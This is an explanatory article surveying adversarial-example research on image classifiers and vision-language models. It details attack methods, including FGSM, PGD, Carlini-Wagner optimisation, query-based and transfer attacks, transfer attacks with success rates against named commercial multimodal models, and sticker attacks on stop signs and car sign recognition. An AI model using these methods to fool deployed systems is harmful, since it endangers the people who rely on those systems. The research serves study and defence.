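Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers on defences against small perturbations and found more than fifty in which the attacker receives a random input from the dataset and may change it by at most ε. Many of these papers claimed to improve security, but few described a real system that someone would attack in this way. Gilmer and colleagues proposed five other sets of rules for the attacker and looked for a realistic attack to match each one.

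| What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|
| A given input with a change nobody can detect | none found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | a pirated boxing match that must stay watchable while it evades copyright matching |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | a disguise that gets a banned person past cameras and guards |
| Any input with the required content | a spam advertisement or a working piece of malware |
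| Anything at all | whatever unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" (Gilmer et al., 2018) argues that attackers would usually have easier options, even in the scenarios other researchers used to motivate their work. The best-known scenario is a stop sign subtly altered so that a self-driving car misreads it. Someone who wanted to cause a crash could cover the sign with a bag or knock it over, which requires no knowledge of machine learning. Signs also blow over in the wind, so the car has to cope with missing signs anyway.

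Gilmer and colleagues also discuss the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. If a defence lowers clean accuracy from 95% to 87%, the attacker needs about 8 tries on average instead of 20. They argue that researchers should assume a defence that raises test error makes a system less secure, unless they can show that the loss is worth it for a specific threat.

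Nobody had broken the leading MNIST defence of the time within its ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, but attacks that ignored the budget succeeded. Changing only background pixels, which left the digit readable, reduced the defence's accuracy to 0%. Drawing a random line across a digit also worked, after a median of six tries and with no knowledge of the model. These results don't refute the defence's claim, which covers only changes within the budget.

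Goodfellow gives the most direct reply in the same paper. His co-authors suggest that a classifier with errors in a larger volume of the input space should be easier to attack. He answers that volume rarely matters, and that defenders should ask whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between models. A simple attack that takes a single step based on the gradient can reach only a set of inputs with zero volume, yet undefended models fail on nearly all of them. Goodfellow also argues that small-perturbation research is useful basic science whose lessons may later matter for security.

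He would settle the accuracy question by estimating how often attackers appear. If a share p of inputs comes from attackers, a model's overall accuracy is

(1 − p) × clean accuracy + p × accuracy under attack

A defence that loses 5 points of clean accuracy and gains 45 points under attack is worthwhile when p, the share of inputs that are adversarial, is above 5 / (5 + 45), or 10%. For one published defence, the break-even share was 7.1%. This calculation depends on the assumed attack. If real attackers draw lines across digits instead of staying within the perturbation budget, the defence may not provide the 45-point gain.

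Later evidence on phishing mostly supports Gilmer and colleagues. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of a commercial phishing detector that examines images of web pages. Among 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain, the researchers found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had used simple methods such as cropping, masking and blurring, with no sign of optimisation. However, the sample would have missed any carefully optimised page that the detector confidently misclassified.

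### Noise that looks like something

Some inputs fool classifiers without being altered versions of an original. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, mention the "fooling images" that Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune described in 2015. People can't recognise anything in these pictures, yet a network assigns each one a specific label with high confidence.

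A fooling image is not an adversarial example under the norm-ball definition, because there is no x to measure the change from and no true label to preserve. It is one under the broad definition, because somebody designed it to cause a mistake. It is also a spoofed input, because it carries the signal for a label without the thing itself. The classifier's error is partly due to the test, since a network with 1,000 labels and no "none of these" option has no correct answer to give, although it could have spread its probability over many labels. Reznik and colleagues add that ordinary training teaches a classifier to tell objects from one another, but not necessarily from things that aren't objects.

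### Changes that sway people too

The definition assumes that a perturbation that fools the classifier does not fool people. Gilmer and colleagues cite evidence that small adversarial perturbations can also fool people who have limited time to look. Tramèr and colleagues cite an ℓ∞ change of 16/255 that can make a picture of a cat look like a printed shower curtain, and "shower curtain" is also an ImageNet label. Reznik and colleagues cite several studies of adversarially trained networks, which learn from perturbed versions of their training images. In these studies, images optimised to control the networks' answers also changed people's answers.

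So the oracle that defines the true label has to specify viewing conditions, such as how long people look. A picture that people misread at a glance but read correctly after a few seconds is still an adversarial example if the true label is the answer they give after a careful look. If most people keep giving the new answer however long they look, the true label has changed and the classifier's new answer is correct.

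Reznik and colleagues tested whether robust networks classify images roughly as people do, as these results might suggest, using pictures designed to make two such networks disagree. They chose four networks that resist ℓ∞ changes of 4/255 on ImageNet and paired them in all six ways. For each pair, a search program adjusted the input of an image generator until one network confidently gave one label and the other a different one. The labels came from a set of eight, including lion, race car and container ship. The resulting 1,008 pictures contained object-like shapes, though some were hard to describe. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten judging each picture.

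The four networks matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, while the majority view of the other participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The networks still matched people's choices only about 50% of the time on pictures where all ten people agreed.

The 50% average is weaker evidence than it seems, because the experiment's design guaranteed it. The two networks in a pair always gave different labels and people had to choose one of them, so each choice matched exactly one network. The experiment could still have found a network whose labels people consistently chose, but it did not. In the researchers' simulation, a network that shared people's category boundaries would have scored about 86%.

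Networks that were not used to make the pictures provide a fairer comparison. On average, 17 other robust ImageNet models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often. The pictures were selected for disagreement, so neither figure describes everyday photographs.

These results are consistent with the networks' claimed robustness. Training within a norm ball controls a classifier's answers close to the training images, and most of these pictures probably lie far outside any such ball. Robust training does not directly constrain the classifier's answers there, even though people had clear opinions about the pictures.

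## How adversarial examples are computed

The four conditions define an adversarial example but give no way to find one, and trying every allowed change is hopeless. With a budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to 17 settings, which makes about 10^3,780 possible pictures. Attackers treat the search as an optimisation problem instead. They look for the allowed change that makes the classifier most wrong, as measured by the loss L:

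maximise L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, while an attack adjusts the picture to raise it.

### The fast gradient sign method

The easiest case is a linear classifier, whose score is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, with one weight per input value. Adding δ to the input changes the score by w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + …. If each input value can change by at most ε, the attacker raises the score most by adding ε where the weight is positive and subtracting ε where it is negative, so that every term raises the score. The total increase is ε × m × n, where n is the number of input values and m is the average absolute value of the weights.

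Suppose a classifier of CIFAR-10 images has 3,072 inputs and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. With ε = 8/255:

- A change aligned with the weights moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96.
- A change of the same size with random signs typically moves it by √3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.017.

The random terms mostly cancel out, so their sum grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The aligned change therefore shifts the score about 55 times (√3,072) as much as random noise typically does, and for a 224×224 photograph the ratio would be about 388. If the classifier's score is 0.5 above its threshold, the aligned change takes it well below, while random noise would need 29 times its typical effect to reach the threshold. The two changes have the same ℓ∞ norm and the same ℓ2 norm.

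In a neural network, the gradient g of the loss with respect to the pixels takes the place of the weights. For a small change, the loss is approximately

L(x + δ, y) ≈ L(x, y) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + …

The same argument then gives the best change as ε times the sign of each entry of g. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker clips any value outside the valid range of 0 to 1. The method needs only one gradient, which takes about as much computation as one training step on that picture. For an ℓ2 budget, the best change under the same approximation is proportional to the gradient, so pixels with a larger gradient change more. To get a particular wrong label t, the attacker subtracts the sign of the gradient of L(x, t), which makes t more likely.

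Goodfellow and colleagues first tested the method on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s, where the approximation is exact. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.25, the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A neural network that classifies all ten digits mislabeled 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A budget of 0.25 is large, but MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white and people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a network mislabeled 87.15% of the altered images at a budget of 0.1 on rescaled pixel values.

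### Projected gradient descent

A network is only roughly linear, so the gradient at the original picture can be a poor guide by the time the change reaches its full size. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient at each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard white-box attack. The update is

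xᵗ⁺¹ = Π[xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y))]

where xᵗ is the picture after t steps, α is the step size and Π, the projection, brings the result back within the budget. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original picture.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Move every value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Reset any value that is now more than ε from its original to the edge of the allowed range, and clip it to a valid colour.
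5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

For example, suppose a red value is again 120, with ε = 8 and α = 2 on the scale from 0 to 255. If it starts at 123 and the gradient is positive for three steps, it moves to 125, then 127, then 129, which the projection reduces to the upper limit of 128. If the next gradient is negative, it moves to 126. Mądry and colleagues used these values of ε and α with 7 steps in training and 20 in their hardest CIFAR-10 test. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used a similar setup on small pictures of clothing, with 20 steps of size ε/4 and three random starts.

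The extra steps matter most against a network that already has some resistance. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples, a defence covered in a later section, then attacked it with several methods, using a budget of 8/255 each time.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

PGD can stop at a point where every small step lowers the loss, even though a picture with higher loss exists elsewhere in the allowed range. To see how often this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starts on each of several pictures. The runs ended at different points, but their final losses were very similar. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, though they acknowledged that isolated points with much higher loss could exist. More steps and starts still strengthened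 the attack a little, reducing accuracy on their MNIST network from 93.2% with 40 steps and one start to 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 starts.

A picture that the classifier gets right can also have a higher loss than one it gets wrong. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SDM*, give an example with two altered versions of the same picture, both within 8/255. In the first, the correct label has a probability of 30.3% and the next label 20.2%, so the classifier is still right. In the second, the correct label has 34.7% but a wrong label has 57.5%, so the attack succeeds. The loss depends only on the correct label's probability, so it is higher for the first picture (1.196) than for the second (1.057), and an attack that maximises the loss would end up with the first. The researchers propose maximising the gap between the probabilities of the most likely wrong label and the correct one. Part of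 this idea dates from a 2016 attack that compared the scores of competing labels. On the CIFAR-10 network in the table above, PGD with the 2016 objective did no better than ordinary PGD, leaving 46.8% accuracy after 30 steps.

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial example exists, so researchers measure robust accuracy with a combination of attacks, such as the AutoAttack package, and with attacks adapted to the defence.

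### The smallest change that works

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, asked a different question. Instead of fixing a budget and looking for the worst picture within it, they looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t:

minimise ‖δ‖ such that the classifier labels x + δ as t and every value of x + δ lies between 0 and 1

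Gradient methods can't handle the label condition directly, because a label either changes or doesn't, with no slope to follow. Szegedy and colleagues had already replaced it with a loss in their 2013 work. Carlini and Wagner compared seven possible replacements and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the usual choice until then, was the worst. Their attack for the ℓ2 norm solves

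minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max(highest score among the other labels − score of t, −κ)

The scores are the network's outputs before softmax turns them into probabilities. If the highest competing score is 7 and the target's score is 4, f is 3, and the attack reduces that gap. When κ = 0, f stops falling once the target label leads, and the remaining optimization mainly shrinks the change. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the target leads by κ points. This produces a more confident mistake but usually requires a larger change.

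The constant c balances the two aims. If it is too small, the attack rarely reaches the target label, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. In their comparison of objectives, Carlini and Wagner used repeated halving to try 20 values of c for each picture, with 10,000 optimisation steps per value. That made 200,000 steps per picture, compared with 20 steps for a typical PGD attack. Most runs were close to their final result within 1,000 steps. To keep every pixel valid, they set x + δ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and optimised w. Any w gives a valid picture because tanh lies between −1 and 1.

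The changes can be so small that rounding to whole colour values makes the attack fail. The attack then adjusts single pixels until it works again. Carlini and Wagner fooled an ImageNet network by changing only the lowest-order bit of each colour value, a difference of one step out of 255. Their attacks also succeeded on 100% of the images against defensive distillation, a training method that had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%.

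The same kind of objective works on models that answer in words. NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes a white-box attack on PaliGemma 2, an open model that takes a picture and a question. The picture showed a red traffic light, and the question was "should I stop or go?" At each step, the attack raised the model's score for "go" relative to "stop". After 4 steps "stop" led by 13.1 to 11.8, but after 8 steps "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20 steps by 13.7 to 5.6. The attack could also make the model answer "eject", because a language model can output any word in its vocabulary, including ones the application's designers never expected.

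### Attacks that only query the model

Without the weights, an attacker can't compute the gradient but may be able to estimate it. If the system returns scores, the simplest method is to raise one input value slightly, query the model and see how the score changes, then repeat this for every other value. Estimating one gradient this way for a CIFAR-10 image takes 3,073 queries, one for each input value and one for the original image. A 20-step PGD attack would need about 61,000 queries, or about 3 million for a 224×224 photograph.

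Estimating the gradient with random patterns takes fewer queries. The attacker shifts every value slightly up or down at random, queries the model, then reverses the pattern and queries again. The difference between the two scores gives the slope along that pattern. Averaging many patterns, each multiplied by its slope, gives a rough gradient. In the linear example above, 50 patterns (100 queries) give the right direction for only about 55% of the 3,072 inputs, but a full-size step in the estimated directions still moves the score by about 0.10, nearly six times as far as random noise. With 1,000 patterns (2,000 queries), about 72% of the directions are right and the score moves by about 0.42, compared with 0.96 for an attacker who knows the weights.

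The success rate then depends on how close the picture is to the threshold. If the score has to move by 0.3, the attack with 100 queries almost always fails and the one with 2,000 almost always succeeds. Real networks are harder to attack this way than the linear example because their gradient changes with the picture, so the attacker has to re-estimate it at every stage.

Some systems return only a label, and a small change to the picture usually leaves that label unchanged. The attacker therefore works from the decision boundary, the border between inputs that get different labels. If the original picture shows a frog, the attacker starts with a picture that the classifier already calls a truck and blends it with the frog, using repeated halving to find the point where the label is about to switch. Eight queries locate the border to within 1/256 of the distance between the pictures. The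 attacker then tries small random changes around that point. The average of the changes that keep the label "truck" shows which way the border faces. The attacker uses this to move along the border towards the frog, then repeats the process.

Every picture kept on this path fools the classifier, but the attack succeeds only if the picture is within ε of the frog when the queries run out. Each answer reveals only which side of the border a picture is on. This is much less information than a score, so label-only attacks generally need more queries than score-based ones. They also leave a trace, because the system's operator can see thousands of nearly identical pictures arriving.

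### Transfer from a substitute model

An attacker can avoid most queries by making the adversarial example on another model, called a substitute or surrogate, and sending only the result to the target. The substitute may be a public model or one that the attacker trained on the target's answers. This works because adversarial examples often transfer between models, even ones with different designs or training data.

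Different models often make the same mistake, too. Goodfellow and colleagues used a neural network to generate adversarial digits, then tested them on a much simpler linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. The researchers attribute this to different models learning similar weights from similar data. To fool the target model, the change to the input only has to point roughly in the direction of that model's gradient.

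Transfer attacks are weaker than direct attacks, and their strength depends on how similar the substitute is to the target. Direct 20-step PGD reduced the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' robust CIFAR-10 network to 45.8%. Examples made with 7 steps of PGD on a separately trained copy with the same robust training reduced it to 64.2%. Examples from a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%, almost its clean accuracy. Ordinary networks are much easier targets. An attacker with a poor substitute may wrongly conclude that a model is secure.

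### Transfer to commercial vision-language models

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the weights of their main models, so transfer is the most practical route for a subtle attack on those models. They describe pictures in free text, so for them mislabeling a picture means describing something that isn't in it.

Most recent attacks start with two images: a source, which should still look the same to people after the changes, and a target, which shows what the attacker wants the model to describe. The attacker uses a PGD-like program to change the source until several open CLIP-type image encoders produce similar outputs for it and the target. The attacker hopes that the commercial model's own encoder will respond in a similar way.

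To score the attack, researchers usually ask the commercial model to describe both the altered source image and the target image. Another model, GPT-4o, rates the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1, and a rating of about 0.5 or more counts as success. Attacks typically run for 300 steps with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, twice the common CIFAR-10 budget.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) claimed success rates above 90% on OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. Its method, M-Attack, matches random crops of the pictures as well as their overall content. The success rate depends on the setup. In *DarkLLM* (2026), M-Attack reached only 65% on GPT-4o, apparently with a single CLIP model as the substitute.

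The 2025 attack does much worse on newer models. In *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026) measured 23.4% for M-Attack on GPT-5.4, 49.2% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 26.8% on Gemini 3 Flash, compared with 44.5%, 76.8% and 50.8% for their own attack. Their attack smooths the gradient before each step, on the theory that its fine-grained detail reflects quirks of the substitutes that other models don't share. Several attacks from before 2025 scored 0% or 1% on the same models.

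The newest results are from Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Their attack uses five substitute models and matches groups of small image regions as well as whole pictures. It also varies the picture's brightness and colour balance at each step, so that the adversarial change does not depend on one exact set of pixel values. In August 2026 they tested it and two earlier attacks on five commercial models, with 1,000 pairs of pictures for each.

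| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

A better attack succeeded roughly twice as often against the GPT-5.6 models as earlier attacks had, so the earlier success rates were low mostly because those attacks were weak. A low success rate for any one attack is therefore poor evidence that a model is robust.

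Both teams measured their own attacks, but their figures for older methods agree well. On GPT-5.4, Yuan and colleagues measured 37.9% for M-Attack-v2, and Jia and colleagues measured 38.3%. A greater concern is that Jia and colleagues chose some of their attack's settings by testing it on six commercial models, where it later averaged 75.0%. It averaged 66.7% on the five models in the table, which were not among those six, so 66.7% is the better estimate of how the attack would do on a model the attacker has never queried.

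An attack also counts as a success in these tests if the two descriptions merely seem to share a subject. The average similarity for GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.51, so many of its descriptions matched the target only loosely. An attacker who needs a precise wrong answer would succeed less often.

Untargeted attacks, which only need to make the model give a wrong answer, are easier than targeted ones. In *SGHA-Attack* (2026), 67% of the attacks on Claude 3.5 made it misdescribe the picture, but only 26% produced the intended description. *Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision-Language Pre-training Models via Surrogate-Specific Bias Correction* (2026) reports success rates of about 67% for untargeted attacks on both Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. It counts an attack as successful when the description matches the picture poorly, so its figures are not directly comparable with those in the table.

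The attacks depend heavily on using several substitute models. When Yuan and colleagues replaced their three CLIP models with one, the success rate of their attack fell to 6% on GPT-5.4, 23% on Claude and 14% on Gemini. Letting the target model reason before answering changed the success rates by no more than three points, to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6 and 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers suggest that the attack corrupts what the model sees before reasoning starts, so longer reasoning cannot recover what was in the picture.

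Simple image processing helps somewhat more. Jia and colleagues applied it to 100 altered pictures for each of the six models they had used for tuning. Saving the pictures as JPEG files reduced the attack's average success rate from 85.5% to 80.3%, and replacing each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood reduced it to 60.5%. The attack had not been designed to survive either step.

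## Attacks on physical objects and deployed systems

An attacker who submits an image file chooses every pixel value in it, but one who puts a sticker on a road sign controls only part of the sign's surface and can't choose the distance, angle or light of the photograph the classifier receives. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes further limits. The attacker cannot change the background, which digital attacks usually alter along with the object. A very faint change may not register on the camera's sensor, so a physical change has a minimum strength as well as a maximum. Printers also reproduce only some colours, and do so inexactly.

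Early tests of physical attacks gave mixed results. In 2016, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that the photos could still fool a classifier. But they photographed the pages almost straight on and used printed markers to straighten each photo. Other researchers found that ordinary adversarial examples often stopped working after small changes of viewpoint, which suggested that systems with cameras might be fairly safe.

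### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, dealt with the viewpoint problem by building the expected changes into the optimisation. The attacker first lists what might happen to the image on its way to the classifier, such as rotation, zoom, a change in brightness or camera noise, and sets a range for each. Let t be one random combination of these transformations. The attacker then looks for the altered image x′ that solves

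maximise the average over t of log P(target label | t(x′))

subject to the average over t of d(t(x′), t(x)) < ε

where d measures how different the two images look after the same transformation. Athalye and colleagues call the method expectation over transformation (EOT), "expectation" being the statistical term for an average.

The attack works much like PGD, but each step averages the gradient over a batch of random transformations. If raising one colour value helps the attack by 4 units when the camera is on the left and hurts it by 4 units when the camera is on the right, the average is zero and the program leaves that value alone. It keeps raising a value that helps by 1 unit from either side. The resulting pattern works across the chosen range of views, and a wider range generally requires a larger change.

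For flat images, the researchers allowed rotations of up to 22.5 degrees either way and zoom between 0.9 and 1.4 times. They altered 1,000 ImageNet pictures, each with a randomly chosen target label, and tested each one under 1,000 random transformations. The network chose the target label 96.4% of the time on average. Its accuracy was 70.0% on the transformed originals and 0.9% on the transformed altered pictures.

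To attack a solid object, the attacker changes the colour pattern on its surface, and the transformation includes rendering the object from a given angle. In a fixed pose, every pixel of the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute. In simulation, 200 such patterns across ten objects produced the target label in 83.4% of views on average, though some patterns did much worse.

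Athalye and colleagues then 3D-printed two of these objects in colour, after adding lighting changes and the printer's colour errors to the list of transformations. They photographed each one 100 times from many viewpoints. The network labeled a turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, chose another wrong label in 16 and got it right in 2. It labeled a baseball "espresso" in 59, chose another wrong label in 31 and got it right in 10. The network had classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. When it did not label the turtle "rifle", it often chose "revolver" or "holster", so even the failed attempts had moved its answer towards the target. The test covered only two objects and one network, whose weights the researchers knew. It proves that such objects can exist but gives little evidence of how easily an attacker could make one for an unknown system.

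### The adversarial patch

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be small. Their attack changes only the part of the scene covered by a printed sticker. They used EOT, but averaged over many background photographs and sticker positions as well as rotations and sizes. The same sticker can therefore work in scenes its designer never saw, and anyone could download and print the design.

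"Adversarial Patch" (2017) describes a printed sticker that makes image classifiers report a toaster. In a demonstration, the VGG16 network classified a table with a banana on it as "banana" with 97% confidence. After the researchers placed the sticker on the table, the network classified the scene as "toaster" with 99% confidence. The researchers also pasted patches digitally at random positions on 400 test photographs for each patch size. Patches optimised on four networks also worked on a fifth that was not used to make them, and all the optimised patches produced the "toaster" label far more often than a photograph of a real toaster of the same size. A patch disguised as a tie-dyed peace sign kept much of its effect.

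Brown and colleagues attribute the attack's success to how image classification works. A photograph may contain several things, but only one label counts as correct, so the network learns to find the most prominent item. The optimised patch is more prominent to the network than any real object. It is also a spoofed input, because it carries an exaggerated signal for a toaster when no toaster is present. A defence against small changes to every pixel does not necessarily protect against large changes to a few pixels.

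The attack was weaker against a third-party phone app. The printed patch had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture. The researchers had not adjusted its colours for printing, which may explain part of the weaker result.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a stop sign that a classifier would read as a 45 mph speed limit and that passers-by would take for a sign with graffiti on it. Their method, RP2, works as follows:

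1. Photograph a stop sign from many distances and angles, and add computer-made variations in cropping and brightness.
2. Compute a change that may cover the whole sign, with a penalty that concentrates it in a few places. These are the places where the classifier is easiest to mislead.
3. Draw a mask over those places, in shapes that resemble graffiti, and compute the change again inside the mask only, averaging over all the photographs.
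4. Penalise colours that the printer can't reproduce, then print the result, cut it out and stick it on the sign.

The researchers photographed the altered signs from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet and angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. One classifier was trained on American signs and the other on German signs, with American stop signs substituted for the German ones. The table shows how often each classifier gave the intended speed limit.

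| Classifier and alteration | 15 fixed positions | Frames from a moving car |
|---|---|---|
| American, printed poster covering the sign | 100% | 100% |
| American, stickers resembling graffiti | 66.7% | not reported |
| American, stickers resembling abstract art | 100% | 84.8% |
| German, stickers resembling abstract art | 80% | 87.5% |

These figures describe classifiers that the researchers trained themselves and whose weights they knew. The American one had an accuracy of only 91% on unaltered images. The researchers also cropped the sign out of every photograph by hand, whereas a car must first find the sign in the scene. When they cropped the images semi-randomly instead, the abstract stickers produced the intended label about 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The top two labels often had similar probabilities. At 5 feet and 15 degrees, for example,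 the American classifier gave "45 mph" a probability of 39% and "stop" 30%.

### Commercial traffic-sign recognition

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four cars from a list of five recent models that included the 2023 Tesla Model 3 and the 2023 Toyota Camry, without revealing which four. Two of the four could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limit signs.

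The researchers tested hiding attacks, which aim to stop a car from recognising a real sign. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using two public sign detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They chose the three published methods, including RP2, that had already transferred between models in physical tests. They tested each method on ten combinations of car, sign type and substitute detector, with three runs per combination at 5 mph on a sunny car park roof. An attack succeeded if the car failed to show the sign when the driver needed it.

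| Method | Transfer success reported by its inventors | Combinations that worked on the cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 1 of 10 |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 1 of 10 |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0 of 10 |

The attacks succeeded in 2 of the 30 combinations (6.67%), compared with an average success rate of 51.6% in the original papers. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car in all three runs. A sticker method first published in 2017 could reliably defeat one function of a car from 2023 or 2024, while the method with the best published record failed in every test. The failures probably weren't caused by poor reproductions of the attacks, because the rebuilt versions did about as well as the originals, or better, on the public detectors they were made for.

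Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of five brands, even though the researchers tested only one model from each of four of them.

### Why a car that remembers signs is harder to blind

In three of the four cars, the researchers found a design they call spatial memorisation. They showed a parked car a sign for 1 to 3 seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The car continued to behave as though the sign were there until it passed the location.

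This changes how many times an attack has to work. Suppose a car has n separate chances to notice a sign as it approaches, and the attack succeeds at each one with probability p, independently of the others. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = pⁿ

chance of making the car accept a fake sign = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the abstract stickers had ten independent chances, each with their 84.8% per-frame success rate, they would hide the stop sign every time on only 19% of approaches. A fake sign with a 10% chance of fooling the car each time would succeed at least once on 65% of approaches. Neighbouring video frames resemble each other, so real figures would be less extreme, but hiding a sign would still require more consistent success than faking one. Wang and colleagues found that some attacks with success rates of 50% to 90% by older measures fell to 6.6% or less once they took memory into account,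 even when the attacker had full access to the model.

Poor transfer from the public detectors to the cars' own software probably matters at least as much as the cars' memory of signs in explaining why attacks failed on the road. Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car that did not remember signs resisted every attack, and the car that was fooled twice did remember them.

Fake signs have worked better, as the formula predicts. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025), Ma, Wang and colleagues used an image generator to make patterns that look like advertising logos or graffiti but that sign detectors classify as a stop sign or speed limit. An attacker could put one on a billboard, a T-shirt or the back of a van without touching a real sign. They report a 97% success rate on the commercial systems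 of two leading car brands, with two types of sign. In a simulated car, the patterns always triggered unnecessary emergency stops.

They also found a flaw in an earlier attack of the same kind. In their user study, 68% of participants recognised its patterns as real traffic signs, so a car that stops for one of them is not making the sort of mistake the attack was supposed to cause. An independent team still needs to confirm the 97% figure, since the two studies of commercial cars share some researchers and the newer one covers only two brands.

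### Light, shadow and other sensors

*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) surveys many ways to mislead a car's camera without printing a pattern on a road sign. In one experiment, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, which a classifier then read as 80 km/h. Others used shadows, or LEDs that flicker too fast for people to notice but leave stripes in the camera's image. One team made reflective patches that are hard to notice by day and affect the camera only when a car's headlights hit them at night.

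Gupta and Passerone rate the capability needed to attack a camera as low, because an attacker needs only a line of sight and something like a printed patch. They rate attacks on lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses, as medium, and attacks on radar as medium to high. The camera rating covers the equipment an attacker needs and not the chance of success, which was 2 in 30 for the stickers that Wang and colleagues tested on cars.

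Cars with several kinds of sensor can check one against another. Waymo's current robotaxi has 13 cameras, 4 lidar units and 6 radar units, according to the survey, while Tesla relies on cameras alone. Extra sensors should help most against a fake pedestrian or vehicle, because lidar can detect that its shape is wrong. They help less with speed limits, because only a camera can read the number on the sign, although a stored map may provide another way to check the limit.

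The road attacks in the survey are demonstrations by researchers. The survey also mentions two accidents, a fatal crash of a Tesla on Autopilot in Florida and a self-driving Uber's collision with a pedestrian in Arizona, but neither involved an attacker.

Repeated patterns can also mislead systems that estimate distance instead of classifying objects. In September 2026, the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* described an attack on stereo cameras, which estimate distance by comparing two views of the same scene. Researchers projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a car, and the vehicle behind it judged part of the car to be closer than it was, enough to trigger braking. This kind of error can also occur without an attacker, for example when a camera faces a striped fence.

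### Files that must still run

An attacker modifying malware does not have to account for camera angles, because the detector receives exactly the file the attacker sends. However, the file must still work after the change. Biggio and colleagues handled this by letting their simulated attacker add PDF keywords but not delete them. In general, an attacker can use a gradient to find how to change the classifier's features, but there may be no working file with the resulting features.

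Network intrusion detectors classify records of traffic as normal or malicious, and some features in a record depend on one another. If a record lists 10 packets and 5,000 bytes in total, the average packet size must be 500 bytes, so an attack that raises only the average to 600 describes traffic that cannot exist. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that such links between features make gradient attacks on these detectors impractical, especially since outsiders rarely have the model's weights or a way to query it.

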